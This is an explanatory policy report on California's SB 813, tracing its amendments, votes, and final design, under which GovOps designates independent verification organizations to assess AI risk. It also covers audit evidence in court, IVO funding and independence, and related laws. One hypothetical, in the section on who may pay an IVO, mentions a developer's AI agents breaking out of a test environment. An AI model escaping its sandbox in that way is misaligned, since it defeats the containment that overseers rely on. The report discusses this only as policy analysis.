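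Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, offered to support the bill if the Legislature could appoint some of the commissioners, so that no single branch of government would have undue influence. McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly choose the civil society member and the Senate Rules Committee choose the workers' representative. But another amendment replaced the president of the accountancy board with an accountant appointed by the governor, so the governor's share fell only from five seats to four, still a majority. If a separate bill, AB 1709, became law and created an "e-Safety Advisory Commission", that body would take over the work and the seats in SB 813 would not be created.

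The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It said established standards organizations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more support from its parent agency, or having working groups draft each standard and recommend it to the seven members. The July text adopted neither suggestion, but it kept the commission's existing duty to convene working groups for advice and added duties to consult outsiders as appropriate and draw on the work of national and international bodies.

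The Chamber was right that the seven commissioners could not do the technical work themselves, but few commissions write their own technical documents. The practical question was whether the state would pay for enough people who could do it. In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that this would likely cost tens of millions of dollars, partly for contracts with AI experts.

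The Chamber also asked how the commission would adopt its standards. California's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and allow challenges in court. The bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow that process, or whether the standards would be advisory or binding on companies under other laws. The staff suggested applying the Act to the adoption of the standards, but McNerney did not add such a clause. The Appropriations staff later assumed in their cost estimate that the Act would apply. If so, companies would have had the protections the Chamber wanted, and the standards would have taken longer to change.

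TechNet mainly worried that companies might face several incompatible versions of "best practice", because other states were developing their own frameworks. It also feared overlap with SB 1119 and AB 2023, two bills on companion chatbots that had their own audit rules. Under the amendments, the commission would have had to align its standards with existing frameworks and accept audits done for substantially similar requirements, in both cases "to the extent practicable". This would have reduced duplicate work, but California would still have had its own definition of a system that substantially exceeds the legal minimum. Conflicting voluntary standards are less of a problem than conflicting mandates, because a company can ignore them unless customers or courts come to expect compliance.

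The committee passed the bill 11 to 2 on 1 July, with two members not voting. The amended text came out the next day.

### An audit as evidence

One of the committee's amendments made the bill address court cases again. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under one of the commission's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Staff listed the clause among changes that responded to "further stakeholder feedback" but did not say who had asked for it.

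The clause gave companies less protection than the affirmative defense or the presumption of 2025. An audit would have been one piece of evidence and would not have shifted the burden of proof. The Consumer Attorneys of California had said in 2025 that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with a good standard, so the clause would mostly have written existing practice into the statute.

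In the earlier example of the self-driving fleet, the software's developer could have told the court that an auditor had examined the product. The pedestrian's family could have replied that the audit was old or superficial. They could also have cited the audit if it had found the fault that caused the crash, because the clause covered audits whatever their result. The fleet company could have cited the audit too, but that would not have explained why it sent out vehicles it knew had serious problems.

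A neighboring clause, already in the June text, provided that failing to comply with a standard would not by itself make a company liable. It did not prevent a plaintiff from offering that failure as evidence of carelessness. The bill also did not address how a court should treat a company that had never commissioned an audit. If audits became common, a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have had one, so companies that stayed out of the voluntary scheme would face some pressure to join.

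## The law signed in September 2026 and what it requires

At the start of August 2026, SB 813 still provided for a seven-member commission that would write two tiers of AI standards. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on 5 August. The committee staff's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, gave a likely cost of tens of millions of dollars and described other problems. The Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was to house the commission, had opened five weeks earlier and would have had to take on the work in its first year. The California Department of Technology also objected, although the bill gave it no duties. Under SB 53, the department advises the Legislature on whether to update the definitions that determine which advanced models that law covers. It feared that the commission would consult many of the same people and make competing recommendations.

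### The August rewrite

The committee passed the bill 11 to 3 on 13 August, with amendments that removed the condition tying it to AB 1405. On 24 August, the Assembly voted 54 to 18 to suspend one of its rules, and McNerney replaced most of the text. He removed the commission and both tiers of standards, and gave GovOps the smaller job of deciding who is qualified to assess the risks of AI. Further amendments on 26 August produced the final wording.

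McNerney does not appear to have publicly explained why he gave up the commission. The most likely reason is cost, since Appropriations staff had attributed much of the expense to hiring experts who would turn outside advice into standards, and the amendments removed that task. The move also put the work in the agency that contains the Department of Technology, which should make any overlap with SB 53 easier to manage.

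The rewrite restored part of Fathom's original model by having each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods. Freedman and Hadfield had also wanted the government to state the safety outcomes, but the law contains none. GovOps judges whether an organization is competent to assess risk, while the IVO and its client decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The votes and the signature

Both houses approved the bill on 30 August, but published counts differ. *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, released that night by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, gives the votes as 53 to 4 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The roll calls on LegiScan show 67 to 6 and 39 to 0. The Senate's final analysis of the bill confirms the 67 Assembly votes by listing the members by name, but the bill's official history still gives the Senate vote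 as 37 to 0. The lower figures are probably early counts, because members of both houses can add their votes after the presiding officer announces a result.

The six Assembly members who voted no were all Republicans. Several other Republicans voted yes, including Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, who had not voted when the privacy committee passed the bill in July. In the Senate, seven members had opposed the bill in January. If the roll call of 39 yes votes is right, at least six of them voted for it in August. By then the bill no longer created a new state body or aimed to establish California's own AI standards, so there was much less to oppose.

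The bill reached Newsom on the afternoon of 8 September, and he signed it the next day.

### What GovOps must do by 2028

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. GovOps then has until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. It must publish the requirements and criteria on its website, next to a statement that they do not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system, and then keep them up to date.

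The text, which GovBuddy reproduces, does not set a date for the first designation, so GovOps could meet the 2028 deadline before approving any IVOs.

The law also provides no money for the work and omits the power to charge applicants fees, which earlier versions included. Legislators did not have a useful estimate of the final version's cost. Assembly staff listed the fiscal effect as "unknown". The Senate's analysis reprinted old estimates for designating MROs, lawsuits involving the presumption of reasonable care, and running the commission, all of which had been removed from the bill. The final version should cost far less than the commission would have, but GovOps will still need people who can tell good AI testing methods from bad ones.

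GovOps must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. GovOps must then report the groups' findings to the Legislature, though the law states no deadline. GovOps must also consult other interested parties "as appropriate", including startups, unions and international standards bodies. The working groups guarantee industry a role, as the trade associations had wanted, because AI companies' engineers will help shape the criteria for the organizations that may later assess their employers.

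### Applying to become an IVO

Suppose a small nonprofit tests whether AI models can help people carry out cyberattacks, and it wants to become an IVO. It would send GovOps evidence of its qualifications, along with the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. It would also have to address each of the published criteria and supply whatever documents GovOps needed to verify its claims.

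GovOps would then consider, at a minimum, four things about the applicant:

- whether it assesses the risks of AI systems and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessments
- whether it has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it stays independent of the companies it assesses

GovOps must look at existing standards and best practices, including those of auditors and AI developers, when it develops its detailed criteria. It must keep the criteria consistent with established auditing frameworks as far as practicable.

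The definitions might exclude the nonprofit. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", meaning someone who conducts covered AI audits for others. These audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An organization that tests models for dangerous abilities does not necessarily do that. Under another clause, however, an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. GovOps will probably follow that clause, because the clause would have no purpose if the definition excluded everyone it was meant to help. The Legislature could have avoided the question by defining IVOs separately.

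### Who may pay an IVO

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. It must also be independent of the company in its operations and management, and the company must not control its conclusions.

The bill's 24 August text was stricter. Its definition of an IVO excluded any organization with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it was assessing. Two days later, McNerney dropped the word "financial" from that list and moved the rest into the criteria that GovOps must consider. An organization that earns 80% of its income from one AI developer probably could not have assessed that developer as an IVO under the earlier wording. The law instead treats such dependence as a conflict of interest to identify and manage, and GovOps has to decide how much is too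 much. Assembly staff nevertheless told members before the final vote that the bill required IVOs to be "financially independent".

The ban on payment tied to results prevents the most direct kind of corruption, but an IVO still has an interest in being hired again, and a developer can still choose and change its IVO. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had raised this concern about MROs. It is less serious now because a lenient assessment no longer gives a developer immunity from lawsuits, though a developer could still use one to reassure customers.

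An IVO might also accept help other than fees from a company it assesses. For example, a developer whose AI agents broke out of a test environment might ask an IVO to investigate and give it free access to the developer's models for the work. That access would probably pass the law's test on payment as long as it did not depend on what the IVO found, although the law does not explain how to compare free access with a market rate.

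Operational dependence would be harder to judge. An IVO would usually need access to the company's records and systems, so a strict reading could rule out the investigations that need the most access. A looser reading would cover only organizations that rely on the company to keep running. GovOps would do better to use the looser reading, along with public disclosure of what each company supplied.

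### Reports, suspension and termination

Each IVO must report to GovOps and the Legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods, describe relevant changes in its governance or funding, and update its application. It does not have to include assessment results. The 2025 version of the bill would have given the Legislature more information about AI, because MROs would have reported their combined results and whether companies had made the fixes the MROs prescribed.

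IVOs may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction in any published version, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the original information for five years. They may also redact what they send to GovOps, and the law does not expressly entitle the agency to see the originals.

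Loss of designation is the only penalty in the law. GovOps must consider several grounds in its procedures for suspending or terminating a designation: misrepresentations by the IVO, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and failure to follow appropriate standards. It must also consider lapses in cybersecurity, a ground added on 24 August, because an IVO with deep access to an advanced model could be an attractive target for thieves. The last ground is broad: conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. It could cover an IVO that had repeatedly approved dangerous products, although the law no longer lists harm by an assessed product as a separate ground.

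### What companies do not have to do, or get

No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, sell or use AI in California. An IVO can write a report about a product, and a company can presumably advertise a favorable report, but the law does not create a certificate or define what counts as passing. It also has no safe harbor, a rule that would protect a company from liability if it met a stated condition.

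The law establishes a way to approve independent evaluators of AI, but they will evaluate something only if companies or their customers want them to. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office overstates this when it describes the law as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations of artificial intelligence".

A company that commissions an audit gets limited help in court. The law keeps the July clause that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. However, the audit must now follow a standard "identified" under the law. Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read scans, the software misses a tumor, and the patient sues the developer. If the developer can show that an auditor followed an identified standard when examining how the developer tests and updates its software, the jury can weigh the audit along with the other evidence.

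The patient would not have to overcome a presumption, as the May 2025 version would have required. The patient could reply that the auditor reviewed the company's procedures but never measured how well the software detects this kind of tumor. That reply matters more under the final text because an audit of a company's internal processes can now count too. The July version covered only audits "on the system or model", and the August amendments deleted those words.

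Two features of the clause weaken the case for hiring an IVO. First, it applies to any audit that follows an identified standard, so an IVO's work gets no more weight than another auditor's. Second, the law does not specify how a standard becomes identified. GovOps must publish "requirements or criteria", and the working groups help with "the identification of standards", but the law does not expressly require anyone to publish a list of identified standards. Until GovOps or a court settles this, a developer cannot know in advance which audits will qualify.

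### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, the companion law, provides for a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. As Senate staff described the bill in 2025, auditors would enroll with GovOps and could then perform audits required by other laws or regulations. People could use the registry to find an auditor.

A registered auditor mainly checks compliance, while an IVO is supposed to be able to assess the AI itself. For example, an auditor could check whether a developer has the internal processes it needs to follow the framework it published under SB 53. An IVO could test whether the developer's model can help someone build a biological weapon. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could do well in the audit but still do badly in the test.

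GovOps must settle its criteria for IVOs a year before the registry is due, even though the law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor. SB 813 can operate without the registry because the August amendments removed the link between the bills.

### Who supported the final version

The Senate's final analysis listed three supporters on the day of the vote: Fathom, Encode and the AI company Anthropic. It listed one opponent, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies. Both lists were much longer in July. The final lists probably include only organizations that had written to the Senate about the final text, so they are poor evidence that TechNet or the Chamber of Commerce had changed their positions. CalMatters does not list OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent.

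Anthropic based its support on the difference between an audit and a technical assessment. It told senators that independent evaluators would "check the homework" of developers by examining what advanced models can do and whether they could cause a catastrophe. It called the bill a "simple but important step" and added that more work was needed to require developers to put safeguards in place and let outside experts evaluate them. Anthropic would be among the companies IVOs assess, and it already has to comply with SB 53. A voluntary scheme places little burden on it, but its call for binding duties went further than the bill.

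Part of Fathom's case for the bill, which Assembly staff took from a letter about an earlier version, was that companies verified by an IVO would gain a "market advantage" over their rivals. The law does not provide for a certificate, so IVOs will have to create that advantage themselves by producing reports that buyers value.

BSA thought the scheme was premature because AI verification is still developing. It wanted California to rely on national and international accreditation, and argued that companies could manage their risks with established tools such as impact assessments. It also thought the bill had too few safeguards to ensure IVOs were competent. The law leaves most of those safeguards to criteria that GovOps has not yet written, so this objection is hard to judge.

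BSA's best point was about lawsuits. It objected that the bill gave "identified standards" weight in court without defining them, and that courts could come to expect voluntary audits. The first objection is clearly right. The second is possible, but it would depend on how common audits became, and courts could come to expect a common industry practice even without SB 813. BSA's preferred tools also have a limitation, which Anthropic's letter highlights. Companies usually carry out their own impact assessments, so developers would still be checking their own work.

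### Illinois and Congress

Unlike California, Illinois chose to require audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers there will need auditors even if buyers don't reward them for being audited. The same few companies operate in both states, so the Illinois law may create more business than California's for the organizations that GovOps designates, provided they meet Illinois's requirements for auditors.

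In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act has more in common with SB 813. Appropriations staff in Sacramento noted in August that a pending federal draft would create a national center to license independent verification organizations (IVOs). With a federal license, verifiers would not have to apply state by state. It could also make California's designation redundant, depending on whether Congress let states keep their own schemes.
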